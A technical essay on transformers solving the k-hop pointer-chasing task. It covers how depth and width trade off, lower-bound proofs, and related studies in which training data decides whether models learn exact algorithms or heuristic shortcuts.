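In many pointer-chasing problems, several entries can point to the same place. Chains from different starting points then merge, so a few endpoints become much more common than others. A model could exploit this by guessing the common endpoints.

In the k-hop task, no two positions can share a pointer unless both have the null pointer. Suppose two positions that hold the letter a both pointed to position j, which comes right after an earlier a. The first of the two positions is a more recent a for the second, so the second would point to the position right after the first instead of to j. If two chains share a position, then one of them must have started on the other.

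A small alphabet limits the number of separate chains. Every chain ends at the first occurrence of some letter, so a string that uses s different letters contains exactly s chains. One of them is position 1 alone, because no other position points to it. In the string baebcabebdea, which uses five different letters, the other four chains are 12 → 7 → 5, 11 → 9 → 8 → 4 → 2, 6 → 3, and position 10 alone.

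In a string over a four-letter alphabet, three interleaved chains cover every position after the first, which also explains why an average hop covers three positions. A model that no longer tracks its position might still pick a position on the right chain about a third of the time, but this helps little unless it also tracks how many hops it has made.

### Why a larger alphabet needs longer strings

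A larger alphabet would remove these clues, but it also makes each hop longer, as the next table shows.

| Alphabet size | Chance on one hop | Repeating the starting letter on two hops | Average distance for 16 hops | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 48 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 14% | 25% | 112 | 26 |
| 16 | 7% | 12.5% | 240 | 58 |
| 26 | 4% | 8% | 400 | 98 |

With 26 letters, 16 hops cover 400 positions on average, and a string would need about 600 letters for at least 95% of chains starting at its last position to complete all 16 hops. In a string of 99 letters, fewer than one in 100,000 of these chains would do so. On strings that short, a model could get almost every output right by answering null, and the remaining positions would be too rare to train on or measure.

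Longer strings solve this problem but require more computation, because the number of entries in an attention matrix grows with the square of the string's length. A string of 600 letters needs about 36 times as many entries as one of 100. Longer strings would also affect the other explanation Sanford and colleagues proposed, because their models' width would no longer exceed the string's length. If accuracy then fell, the cause could be either the larger alphabet or the smaller width relative to the string.

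Shortening the chain instead keeps the strings manageable but makes the task easier for shallow models. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) limited the task to three hops and sequences of length 30. On average, three hops fit into that length if the alphabet has at most ten letters. The paper's standard transformers reached almost zero loss with three layers, so a task of this size leaves little room to study what a model does when it has too few layers.

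Researchers can also build the chain into the sequence. Saunshi and colleagues used 256-token sequences of four letters, each containing a complete chain of 16 or 32 hops. This avoids null answers, but the probabilities for random strings no longer apply. Their one-layer model scored 48.9% on 16 hops and 49.0% on 32, far above the 31% estimate for letter counting in random strings. Their three-layer model scored 97.2% on 16 hops, compared with 29% for the three-layer model of Sanford and colleagues.

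The generator in *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* shows how clues could enter such data. It places the chain first, then fills the remaining positions with letters that don't interrupt it. Because it chooses the hop lengths and the letters between hops, the filler may reveal more about the chain than random letters would. The one-layer model's 46.8% on 32 hops is close to Saunshi and colleagues' result. Neither paper measured how well a simple guessing rule does on its sequences, and such a rule might score well above 25%.

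## How a wide model can replace depth

Guessing rules based on the small alphabet score below the four-layer model's 39% on 16 hops. Sanford and colleagues' other explanation is that a wide model can store much of the input and use the MLP for part of the computation.

### Collecting the string in one vector

In pointer doubling, each head reads from a single position on the chain, which earlier layers have already found. A wide model can instead copy the string to the position where the answer is needed and use the MLP there to search it, so no head has to attend to the chain.

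Attention returns an average, which normally loses the order of its inputs. The model can preserve that order by giving each position its own coordinate. In the earlier string baebcabebdea, we can number the letters a to e from 1 to 5.

1. Position 1 holds a b, so its value vector has a 2 in coordinate 1 and zeros elsewhere. Position 2 holds an a, so its value vector has a 1 in coordinate 2 and zeros elsewhere, and so on.
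2. The head at position 12 attends equally to all 12 positions. Each coordinate receives one letter's number and eleven zeros, so the average is (2, 1, 5, 2, 3, 1, 2, 5, 2, 4, 5, 1)/12.
3. The MLP at position 12 multiplies by 12 and has the whole string. It can find the latest earlier a, move to the b after it, and carry on from there without any more attention.

A wide enough transformer can solve the task in one layer, however long the chain is. Sanford and colleagues remark that, because their theory puts no limits on the MLP, a width of N or more "trivializes the transformer architecture" and removes any advantage of depth.

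The trained GPT-2 models couldn't do this in quite the same way. In their first layer, the value vector depends on the sum of a letter vector and a position vector, so a head that attends equally to all positions gets little more than letter counts. The first MLP can turn each sum into a code for that letter at that position, which a head in layer 2 can then collect. Alternatively, a head in layer 1 can preserve the order by halving its attention weight with each step back. The average contains one number per letter, and the binary digits of that number mark where the letter occurs, for as many steps as the precision allows. Either way, the model needs heads that spread their attention over many positions.

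Collecting is harder if the sending positions vary from input to input, because two senders may write to the same coordinates. Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer can still deliver the messages. Each sender writes several copies of its message into different slots of the vector, with a 1 beside each copy as a flag. The head averages the vectors, and the MLP multiplies the result by the number of senders. A flag of 1 then marks a slot that only one sender used, and a higher flag marks a collision. The proof chooses the slots so that every message has at least one to itself. This requires far more width than the trained models had. For N = 100 and at most two messages per position, the formula in the proof gives 1,769 slots of at least four numbers each.

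### How much room there is

With four letters and no immediate repeats, each letter after the first has three possibilities and carries log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An input has 99 letters and a first token that gives k, which together need about 161 bits. A vector of 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds 2,048 bits, roughly 13 times as much.

The simple scheme with one coordinate per letter would also fit, taking 99 of the 128 numbers and leaving 29 for everything else the position has to store. GPT-2 divides the width equally among its heads, so each of the four heads outputs 32 numbers. Together they could collect the string in one layer if each took a quarter of it.

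These figures show that there is room for the string, but not that a trained model stores it. Researchers could check this by trying to recover earlier letters from the vector at a single position. Sanford and colleagues did not report such a test.

### What the MLP would have to compute

A model with a complete copy of the string still has to follow all 16 hops. An unrestricted MLP can follow them all at once, but the MLPs in the trained models are small. The models' parameter counts match GPT-2's usual proportions, in which each MLP has one hidden layer of 4m units (512 for m = 128) and about 130,000 weights.

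A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is large enough, but the MLP's 512 units are too few to memorise an answer for every string. Even the 22 letters before the current one allow about 1.3 × 10^11 combinations. The MLP would need a compact method for following the chain, and one hidden layer leaves little room for a procedure with many successive steps.

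Combining storage with doubling would require less. Suppose each position has collected the previous 22 letters by layer 2, and that layer's MLP computes the 4-hop pointer. Layer 3 can then double it to 8 hops and layer 4 to 16, which saves two layers compared with the construction. Given the distribution of hop lengths, four hops fit within the 22-letter window about 95% of the time, and all four 4-hop stretches of a 16-hop chain would fit about 83% of the time.

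A four-layer model that did this reliably would therefore score at least 83%, not 39%. It would also need a head in layer 3 that attends to find^4, and the alignment scores show no such head. The model might still use a smaller window or do the calculation badly, but the published results contain no direct evidence of either.

### Trading width for depth in the trained models

In Sanford and colleagues' models, doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, but it took many more parameters. The table pairs narrow models (m = 128) with wide ones (m = 256):

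| Narrow model | Parameters | Wide model of similar accuracy | Parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 611,712 | 2 layers | 1,613,312 | 2.6 |
| 4 layers | 809,984 | 3 layers | 2,403,072 | 3.0 |
| 5 layers | 1,008,256 | 4 layers | 3,192,832 | 3.2 |
| 6 layers | 1,206,528 | 5 layers | 3,982,592 | 3.3 |

An extra layer adds 198,272 parameters to a narrow model. Doubling the width and the number of heads adds about six times as many to a two-layer model and 15 times as many to a five-layer one.

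The comparison shows that a larger model can make up for a missing layer, but it doesn't show that storage is the reason. The string already fits comfortably in the narrow model, so extra room shouldn't matter much. The wide models also had twice as many heads and twice as many hidden units in each MLP, and either could help. They may also be easier to train. Sanford and colleagues say they chose a larger width than the task requires partly because it helps optimisation and speeds up convergence.

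They summarise the relationship by saying that the error is small if L log m is large enough compared with log k, where L is the number of layers. This rule would make sense if each layer multiplied the number of hops within reach by a factor that grew with the width. But it undervalues width in their models. For four layers and m = 128, L log2 m is 4 × 7 = 28. Doubling the width raises it to 32 and adding a layer raises it to 35, so doubling the width should be worth a little over half a layer, rather than the whole layer it was worth in their models. The experiment used only two widths and at most 16 hops, so it can't establish the form of the rule.

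### The lower bound on depth

A proof that k hops need about log k layers might seem to rule out success with fewer. Sanford and colleagues do prove such a bound, but under several conditions. Write H for the number of heads per layer. The theorem covers causally masked transformers with unrestricted MLPs and numbers of about log N bits, and it makes three assumptions:

- The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true.
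- The number of hops k is even and grows with the input length N, in proportion to N^ξ for some constant ξ above 0 and at most 1/2.
- The product mH is O(k^(1−ε)) for some constant ε between 0 and 1, which means that it grows more slowly than k.

Any such transformer that computes k-hop correctly on every input then has depth L = Ω(log k), meaning that its depth grows at least in proportion to log k.

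The conjecture concerns massively parallel computation, in which many machines work in rounds and exchange messages between rounds. Each machine has too little memory for the whole input. Computer scientists believe that telling whether a graph is one cycle of N points or two separate cycles of N/2 points takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. They often use this conjecture to derive other lower bounds, but it is still an assumption in this proof.

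To connect this problem with k-hop, the proof turns the graph into a string. It replaces the edge between points u and v with nine tokens:

⋆ u † v u † v ⋆ _

A chain that enters this block from the right searching for u finds the second u and hops to the † after it. The next hop goes to v, the token after the first †, so two hops cross the edge from u to v. A chain searching for v crosses the edge in the other direction through the ⋆ tokens.

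The full string lists the blocks for all k edges, repeats this list k/2 times and ends with the name of point 1. From there, k hops cross k/2 edges. The chain returns to point 1 if the graph is two cycles of k/2 points each, and stops on the opposite side of the cycle if the graph is one cycle of k points. The k-hop answer therefore solves the cycle problem.

The remaining step is to simulate the transformer with parallel machines, using one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens, and others to pass data between them. The number of rounds is proportional to the number of layers, so a transformer with too few layers would give a protocol that uses fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

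The limit on mH keeps each machine's memory small. If a vector could hold the entire cycle, one machine could too, and the problem would no longer need many rounds. By assuming this limit, the theorem excludes the storage strategy that Sanford and colleagues suggest their trained models use.

Those models are far from the theorem's setting. With k = 16, k^(1−ε) is below 16, while the narrow models have mH = 4 × 128 = 512. The theorem also describes how depth must grow as k and N grow, with unspecified constants, so it sets no minimum depth for a single model at k = 16 and N = 100. For 16 hops, the proof needs strings of 1,153 tokens from an alphabet of 19 symbols, while the training strings have 99 letters from an alphabet of four. The bound doesn't rule out a four-layer model answering every 16-hop question in the experiment correctly, let alone 39% of them.

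### The price of a single layer

For one hop, it is easier to calculate how large a model must be to make up for having less depth. Sanford and colleagues prove that the size of a one-layer model must grow with the input. They measure size by the product hmp, where h is the number of heads, m the width and p the number of bits per number, and show that this product must be Ω(n) for an input of n tokens. The proof doesn't depend on a conjecture. It also allows any functions for encoding the tokens and decoding the result, so it covers a layer followed by an unrestricted MLP.

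The proof uses a communication problem between Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob has a position in that list. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position. She doesn't know his position, so in the worst case her message must be as long as the list.

Alice and Bob could solve this problem with a one-layer transformer. They build a string in which Alice's bits alternate with tokens that Bob chooses. Bob writes ? before the bit he wants and 0 before all the others, and the string ends with another ?, so the one-hop answer is the bit he wants. For each head, Alice only needs to send Bob the weighted average of the values at her positions and the total weight on those positions. Bob can then calculate what the head returns at the last position. Her message takes mp bits per head, or hmp bits for all heads, up to a constant factor. If hmp were too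 small, the message would be shorter than her list.

Two layers need only constant width for this task, but a single layer needs enough capacity to hold a summary from which Bob could recover any bit of the string, which is close to storing the string itself. Width can therefore replace the missing layer, but the required width grows in proportion to the length of the input.

For inputs as short as those in the 16-hop experiment, this size requirement is trivial. In the proof, Alice rounds each number to 3p bits, so with 99 tokens the proof rules out only models with hmp below about 16. A model with four heads, m = 128 and 16-bit numbers has an hmp of 8,192.

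### Limits that no width removes

Other proofs give limits that hold at any width and precision, but only for transformers without MLPs. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model receives two items followed by a selector and a fixed final token. It must return the first item if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. The task is equivalent to two hops on a string such as `1 a 2 b # 1 #`. The first hop goes from the final `#` to the selector after the earlier `#`, and the second goes from the selector to the item after the matching number.

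They prove that one attention-only layer with one head cannot solve it if the items can appear in both orders, ab and ba. The model returns a when the score for a exceeds the score for b. After multiplication by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, this difference is the sum of a part P that depends on the order of the items and a part S that depends on the selector. The four cases require:

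P(ab) + S(1) > 0, because the answer is a

P(ab) + S(2) < 0, because the answer is b

P(ba) + S(1) < 0, because the answer is b

P(ba) + S(2) > 0, because the answer is a

Adding the first and last lines gives a positive total, but adding the two middle lines gives the same total with a negative sign, which is a contradiction. A wider vector changes the sizes of P and S, but they are still only added together.

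Two heads can solve the task with a width of five. One head favours the first position and the other the second. The selector takes almost no attention in the head it selects but some in the other head, so the selected head gives more weight to its favoured item. In Tesfaye and colleagues' construction, the correct item receives a combined weight of about 0.75 from the two heads, compared with 0.69 for the other item.

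*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* uses a similar argument to prove that one such layer with h heads cannot solve h + 1 hops. The proof builds strings in which each token depends on at most one of h + 1 bits, and the answer after h + 1 hops is the parity of those bits (whether the number of ones is odd).

With h heads, the difference between the scores for the two answers is a sum of h fractions. Multiplying it by all the denominators gives a sum of products with h factors each. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product leaves out at least one of the h + 1 bits. We then add up the result over all possible inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd. Flipping a bit that a product leaves out reverses the sign but doesn't change the product, so the total is zero. A model that always gave the right answer would have a positive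 total, so h heads can't be right on every input of h + 1 bits. This bound may be far from tight, since the known constructions use a number of heads that grows exponentially with the number of hops.

The paper also calculates how much width such a layer can use. For a given number of heads, the output depends on the token vectors only through their dot products with a small set of vectors. With four heads, five possible outputs and a fixed final token, a layer with m = 21 can compute anything a wider layer can, unless an MLP then processes the result.

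An MLP invalidates both arguments because it can combine the collected information in ways that a sum cannot. For parity, one head can average the bits to get the share of ones, and a suitable MLP can compute from this share whether the number of ones is odd. These theorems therefore don't limit the four-layer model, which has both MLPs and further layers. For deeper models, Tesfaye and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Chen, Peng and Wu that an L-layer transformer needs a width that grows as some power of the input length to compose L functions. Like the result for one hop in one layer, this sets a minimum width for replacing depth but doesn't rule out the replacement.

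A model can also beat chance on a task it provably cannot solve. Tesfaye and colleagues show that when every ordered pair of items can occur, a single attention head can get at most 75% of the answers right, compared with 50% for guessing between the two items. The head can reach 75% by arranging the items in a fixed order, answering correctly for every pair that follows that order, and getting half the answers right for the reversed pairs. The one-head models they trained got 65% to 72%, even at widths well above the number of items, and two-head models got 100%.

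## Which solution training selects

Depth and width limit which solutions a transformer can represent, but several of those solutions may fit the same training data. A shallow k-hop model might have learned a guessing rule, an incomplete pointer chase, or a correct method that is very different from pointer doubling and works only on some inputs. Experiments on related tasks have produced all three outcomes, and in several experiments the training data determined which one occurred.

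### Exact shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* describes a pairwise method that reaches logarithmic depth for any finite-state automaton. The method treats each symbol as a table that gives the next state for every current state, so two neighbouring tables combine into one table for both symbols. The vectors' size only needs to grow in proportion to the number of states.

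Many automata need even less depth. For those called solvable, the number of layers needed doesn't depend on the string's length. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every solvable automaton can be split into two kinds of parts: counters that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and memory cells that certain symbols overwrite. One transformer layer can simulate either kind. Automata that can produce every rearrangement of five objects are not solvable, and constant depth is impossible for them at reasonable width and precision unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

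Parity is the simplest example. A single layer can compute it from the share of ones, without using the answer at the ninety-ninth bit to get the answer at the hundredth. A researcher who searched such a model for a component that updates the parity one bit at a time wouldn't find one, even though the model does better than chance.

Training finds solutions to such tasks. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the outputs right on new strings of the same kind. On one task, a walk along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads found the most recent contact with a wall, as in one of the proofs. But the researchers don't claim their models follow the proofs in general.

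In the parity task, the learned solutions became less accurate when the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and much less accurate on strings longer than those in training. The first failure occurs because an MLP that converts counts into parities has no examples from which to learn the answer for, say, 80 ones. Only about one in 3.5 million random strings of 100 bits contains 75 or more ones, and the models saw at most a million strings. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state with each symbol, kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states.

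The paper concludes that an exact shortcut can turn into a statistical one if the model learns only part of it. A model that counts correctly but has learned the parity of only the common counts is nearly always right on the training distribution. Its errors on rare counts don't mean that it is exploiting a bias in the answers.

### Composing operations with too little depth

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for what happens when a network lacks the depth for an efficient method. The researchers trained networks to combine k elements of a group in order. A group is a set of reversible operations, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube, in which performing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set.

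Pointer chasing has a similar structure, because find^1 is a function from positions to positions and k hops apply it k times. The function isn't reversible where chains end, so it doesn't form a group. But in both tasks a network can group the steps in any way as long as it keeps their order, and pointer doubling relies on this.

Marchetti and colleagues first studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and raises the sum to the power k. The network needs the product of all k inputs, but raising a sum to a power also produces many unwanted terms. With two inputs, two units can cancel them:

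z1 · z2 = ((z1 + z2)² − (z1 − z2)²)/4

The network has to combine patterns of plus and minus signs, and the number of patterns doubles with each added input. For k inputs from a cyclic group with g elements (addition on a dial with g positions), the construction uses (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × floor(g/2) hidden units. The table shows this number for a dial with ten positions.

| Elements to combine | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
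|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in a single hidden layer | 30 | 200 | 5,760 | 2,785,280 |
| Hidden layers needed to combine in pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Marchetti and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer cannot, in general, avoid the exponential growth. Deeper networks can avoid it by combining neighbouring elements in pairs, and recurrent networks can avoid it by adding one element at a time. These efficient solutions are constructed by hand, and the only evidence that training finds them is partial and comes from recurrent networks.

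The networks that were too narrow for an exact solution are more relevant to the four-layer k-hop model. Across 2,205 training runs, Marchetti and colleagues found an intermediate range of widths at which networks still performed well by finding partial solutions. In their theory, such solutions can arise because the network learns the task one component at a time, like building up a sound from its frequencies. If it runs out of units, it has only some components of the answer.

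A network in this state can beat chance without a complete method, even when all answers are equally common. Something similar might explain the 39% accuracy on 16 hops, but that is conjecture. The networks in the study had no attention heads, and letters in a random string lack the algebraic structure that makes the components easy to identify.

### Almost perfect on random graphs, near zero on chains

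*When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more accurate model that had not learned the intended algorithm. The researchers gave transformers a graph and asked which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. A revised version appeared at a 2026 conference as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data*.

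The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.08, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. The input was the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 on the diagonal, as if each node were its own neighbour. The model had two layers, one head per layer and a width of 512. It had no causal mask, so every node could attend to every other. Training used a billion graphs, each once, out of more than 10^57 possible ones.

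On new random graphs, the model was almost perfect under a measure that counts a graph as correct only if every pair is correct. Ye and colleagues then tested it on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques. A clique is a group of nodes that are all neighbours of one another. Accuracy on both kinds of graph fell to nearly zero. Adding layers and searching through many training settings did not help.

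The strict measure counts a graph as correct only if every pair is correct, so it makes the fall in accuracy look larger than scoring each pair separately would. A graph of 20 nodes has 190 pairs. If a model got each pair right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only about 2% of graphs right. Near-zero accuracy on this measure therefore shows that the model lacks a reliable method, but the model may still be right about most pairs.

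Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a heuristic based on degree, the number of neighbours a node has. Random graphs of this kind tend to have one large connected part and several small ones, so two nodes with many neighbours are usually in the same part. In the two-chain graph, 16 of the 20 nodes have exactly two neighbours. A rule that uses only degrees must give the same answer for every pair of these nodes, whether they are on the same chain or different ones.

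The model can't rely on degree counting alone, though. If a random graph contains two isolated pairs of neighbours, all four nodes have degree one, so their degrees don't show which nodes are connected. The model is almost perfect on the training graphs, where such small components are common, so it must also do some path tracing.

### How far two layers can reach

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified architecture, called a disentangled transformer, to show that the chains should not have been too long for the model. Each layer appends its result to the existing vectors instead of adding it, which makes the flow of information easier to follow. It has no MLPs, and it replaces the softmax by setting negative attention scores to zero and dividing the others by the number of nodes.

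The intended algorithm multiplies the adjacency matrix A by itself. Each entry of A^m counts the m-step walks between two nodes. A walk can stay at a node for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most m steps apart. One attention layer multiplies three such matrices, one each from the queries, keys and values, so a layer that starts with A^m can produce A^(3m).

Two layers can cover all nine steps of a chain of ten nodes numbered 0 to 9. Before the first layer, each node's vector contains only information about that node and its neighbours.

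1. In layer 1, node 0 has a match with node 2, because both have node 1 as a neighbour. Node 2 also has node 3 as a neighbour, so node 0 now has a record of a connection to node 3. Every other node extends its reach to three steps in the same way.
2. In layer 2, node 0 reaches forwards to node 3 and node 6 reaches back to node 3, so these two match. Node 6 also reaches node 9, and node 0 copies that record. The two ends of the chain are now connected.

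An eleventh node would be out of reach. In general, L layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. Ye and colleagues call 3^L the model's capacity. They also prove that any model with non-negative weights will make an error on some graph whose diameter exceeds this capacity. The proof requires a minimum number of nodes, which is 23 for two layers.

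The proof of the limit has two cases. If a layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes on some graph, one can build a new graph that keeps this error and contains a path longer than 3^L. If no layer makes such an error, information spreads at most 3^L steps, so the model misses connected pairs that are further apart.

Trained models matched the prediction, even though Ye and colleagues did not force the weights to be non-negative. A two-layer disentangled transformer on graphs of 24 nodes was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine steps apart, but not beyond. For a three-layer one on graphs of 64 nodes, the limit was 27 steps. The ordinary two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond nine steps.

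The model failed on both test graphs, a ten-node chain and a clique, even though their diameters of nine and one were within its capacity. Measuring its accuracy at each distance on random graphs had not revealed this weakness.

(The k-hop task doesn't allow this kind of tripling. The position in the middle would have to know which later position points to it, and the causal mask prevents that.)

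### Two channels in the weights

A model should give the same answer if someone renames the nodes of a graph. Ye and colleagues prove that this symmetry, when it holds at every layer and the weights are non-negative, restricts a layer's weights W to the sum of two parts:

W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

Here I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and P and Q are small matrices that the model learns. The symbol ⊗ means replacing each entry of P or Q with a copy of I or J multiplied by that entry.

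The part with I, the algorithmic channel, compares the records of two nodes entry by entry, so the nodes match only if their records share a node. In the first layer, this gives A · I · A = A², which is zero for every pair of nodes in separate parts of the graph.

The part with J, the heuristic channel, adds up the entries in each record before comparing the records, so it loses track of which nodes the entries refer to. On the first layer it produces A · J · A, whose entry for two nodes is the product of their degrees. In the two-clique graph, each node has a degree of ten when it counts as its own neighbour, so the heuristic channel gives every pair a score of 100, even when the nodes are in different cliques. The algorithmic channel gives 10 to pairs in the same clique and 0 to the rest. In deeper layers, the heuristic channel uses the number of longer walks that start at each node, but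 still ignores where those walks end.

The balance between the channels depends on the training data. A connected pair within capacity rewards both channels at first, but has little effect once the algorithmic channel gives it a high score. An unconnected pair penalises the heuristic channel for any score it produces. A connected pair beyond capacity rewards the heuristic channel, because the algorithmic channel gives the pair zero and only the heuristic channel can raise its score.

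The loss function gives these distant pairs a large influence. Let φ be the probability the model assigns to a pair being connected. An unconnected pair pushes the heuristic channel down with a weight of 1, and a connected pair pushes it up with a weight of (1 − φ)/φ, which is about 0.01 at φ = 0.99 and 99 at φ = 0.01. A few pairs that the algorithm cannot reach can therefore outweigh many that it handles well. A rough count of paths suggests that only a few percent of the 20-node training graphs contained a connected pair more than nine steps apart.

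Ye and colleagues observed these dynamics most clearly in a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs. Its weights approached the two-part form without being forced into it. Both channels grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the algorithmic channel kept growing, while the heuristic channel shrank but did not disappear.

### Removing the graphs that are too hard

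The theory suggests fixing this by training only on graphs whose diameter is within the model's capacity. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer model, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%.

The results depended on the maximum diameter of the training graphs. A one-layer model has a capacity of 3. When trained on graphs of diameter up to 2, it handled short chains but failed on longer ones within its capacity. When trained on graphs of diameter up to 4, it struggled even with short chains. A limit of exactly 3 gave the best results, so a model needs training examples that reach the limit of its capacity but don't exceed it.

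Ye and colleagues varied the mixture of training graphs and found that a small number of excessively hard ones did no harm. Models remained perfect on the two-chain test as long as the algorithmic channel accounted for more than roughly 90% of the total squared weight. Below that, accuracy on individual pairs fell along with the channel's share.

The remedy also worked for the ordinary two-layer transformer. Its capacity is 3² = 9, so Ye and colleagues retrained it only on random 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The new model handled the two chains of ten nodes, on which the original had scored nearly zero, and it also did better on the two cliques. Both models had the same architecture and depth, so the original's failure came from its training data.

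The "ordinary" transformer had MLPs and residual connections, but its attention used the same substitute for the softmax as the simplified version. The k-hop models used a real softmax and a causal mask.

Earlier work also links training data to what a transformer learns. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that small transformers could learn to search graphs when given the right training distribution. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies how the diversity of the training data determines whether a simplified transformer learns a shortcut or an induction head, the two-layer circuit for a single hop.

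### Does the same explanation fit the k-hop models?

The k-hop models also trained on a mixture of easy and hard cases, from 0 to 16 hops. Pointer doubling can follow at most four hops with four layers, so 12 of the 17 chain lengths were too long for it. With six layers, it can cover all 17. The six-layer model learned something close to the algorithm, while the four-layer model did not learn it for long chains, as we would expect from Ye and colleagues' theory.

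But the two models also differ in depth, and that alone could explain the result. The four-layer model's performance on short chains is a better test of the analogy. Its error on four hops was only 1.5%, and its heads matched the expected pointers well. If long chains had pushed it towards a heuristic in general, it should have done badly on four hops too.

The difference may arise because the first token of a k-hop sequence gives the number of hops, whereas a graph has no label for its diameter. A k-hop model can therefore use the algorithm when k is 4 and some other rule when k is 16. When a connectivity model raises the scores of distant pairs, it also raises those of unconnected pairs that look similar, so its heuristic interferes with cases that the algorithm could solve.

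The notion of capacity doesn't fully carry over either. Ye and colleagues prove an exact limit for their simplified model, but four hops is the limit only for pointer doubling in four layers, not for every possible method.

The indecisive heads in the four-layer model resemble the heuristic channel but may not play the same role. A head that spreads its attention evenly collects letter counts, much as the matrix J collects degrees, but letter counting is much less accurate than the model on 16 hops. If the model does use a heuristic, it must be a better one, and nobody has separated the model's weights into channels to find out.

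Here too, training can favour a heuristic even when the model could represent a correct method, and high accuracy on the training distribution may not reveal this. The claim that long chains caused the four-layer model's behaviour remains a conjecture. A researcher could test it by training one four-layer model on up to four hops and another on up to 16. If the conjecture is right, the first model should be more accurate on four hops.

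### When an early shortcut gets in the way

The order in which a model sees its training data may also affect which solution it learns. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) studied a task that combines pointer chasing with group composition. Each input is a shuffled list of clauses. One clause gives the value of the first variable, and every other clause defines a variable by applying an operation to the previous variable. To find the value of the fourth variable, a model has to work out which clauses lead to it and what their combined effect is.

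BERT and ALBERT are two architectures that Google researchers originally developed for language. BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. In the first experiment comparing them, both had 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each variable had only two possible values, so chance was 50%. Both models reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable, the last one covered by training. On the fifth and sixth, BERT fell to about chance, but ALBERT continued to do well.

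BERT and ALBERT also differed in how many layers they needed. With enough heads, BERT could do well on the fourth variable with only two layers. ALBERT needed at least four layers for that, and at least six to be nearly perfect on the fifth variable. This is roughly what we would expect if ALBERT handled one clause per layer, which a two-layer BERT can't do for four clauses.

Redman and colleagues describe BERT's solution as a shortcut, which is consistent with its failure on longer chains. But an exact method for up to four clauses could also fail on longer chains, so the failure doesn't show that BERT was guessing. When variables have only two possible values, the fourth variable's value depends only on whether the number of flips among its four clauses is odd. A model could count the flips instead of applying them one after another, although it would still have to find the right clauses.

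In the second part of the study, Redman and colleagues examined whether the models could build on what they had learned. They trained smaller versions, with six layers and one head per layer, on several sets of operations in succession, then tested them on sequences that mixed the sets. ALBERT got about 35% of the fifth variables right, and nearly 60% when training on each new set included some examples from the earlier ones. A model trained on the full mixture from the start got 85%.

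When the researchers instead combined the old and new operations within the same training sequences, ALBERT roughly caught up with its counterpart trained on the full mixture, but BERT did not catch up with its own. They conclude that BERT's shortcut became entrenched in the first stage of training. They base their account of the two mechanisms on attention patterns. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the one before it, while the later layers of BERT concentrated on a single token in the first clause. They acknowledge that causal tests are still needed to confirm that ALBERT works through the clauses in order.

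## What an attention-alignment score counts

The published evidence about how the trained k-hop models work internally consists of alignment scores and plots of a few attention matrices. Each score condenses about 100 rows of attention weights into one number, so heads that behave very differently can get the same score.

### The formula, row by row

To compare a head with find^j, Sanford and colleagues build a target pattern B, a table of the same size as the attention matrix A. It has a 1 in row i at position find^j(i) and zeros everywhere else. If the chain ends before j hops, the whole row is zero. The score is

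score(A, B) = ‖A ⊙ B‖² / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Multiplying by B keeps only the attention weight on each row's target position, so the numerator is the sum of the squares of these weights. In the denominator, ‖B‖ is the square root of the number of rows that have a target, and ‖A‖ depends on how concentrated the head's attention is. A row with all its weight on one position adds 1 to ‖A‖², while a row that spreads its weight evenly over r positions adds 1/r.

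(The printed definition of B swaps rows and columns. Taken literally, it would put every 1 where the causal mask sets the attention weight to zero, so every score would be zero. The surrounding text makes the intended order clear.)

The earlier string baebcabebdea has 12 positions, and seven of them have a 1-hop pointer. A head that always reads from the preceding position reads from the correct target only at position 9, so its score for find^1 is 1/(√12 × √7) = 0.11. A head that reads from the correct target at all seven positions scores 7/(√12 × √7) = 0.76. This is below 1 because the softmax weights in every row sum to 1, so the head also puts weight in the five rows that have no target.

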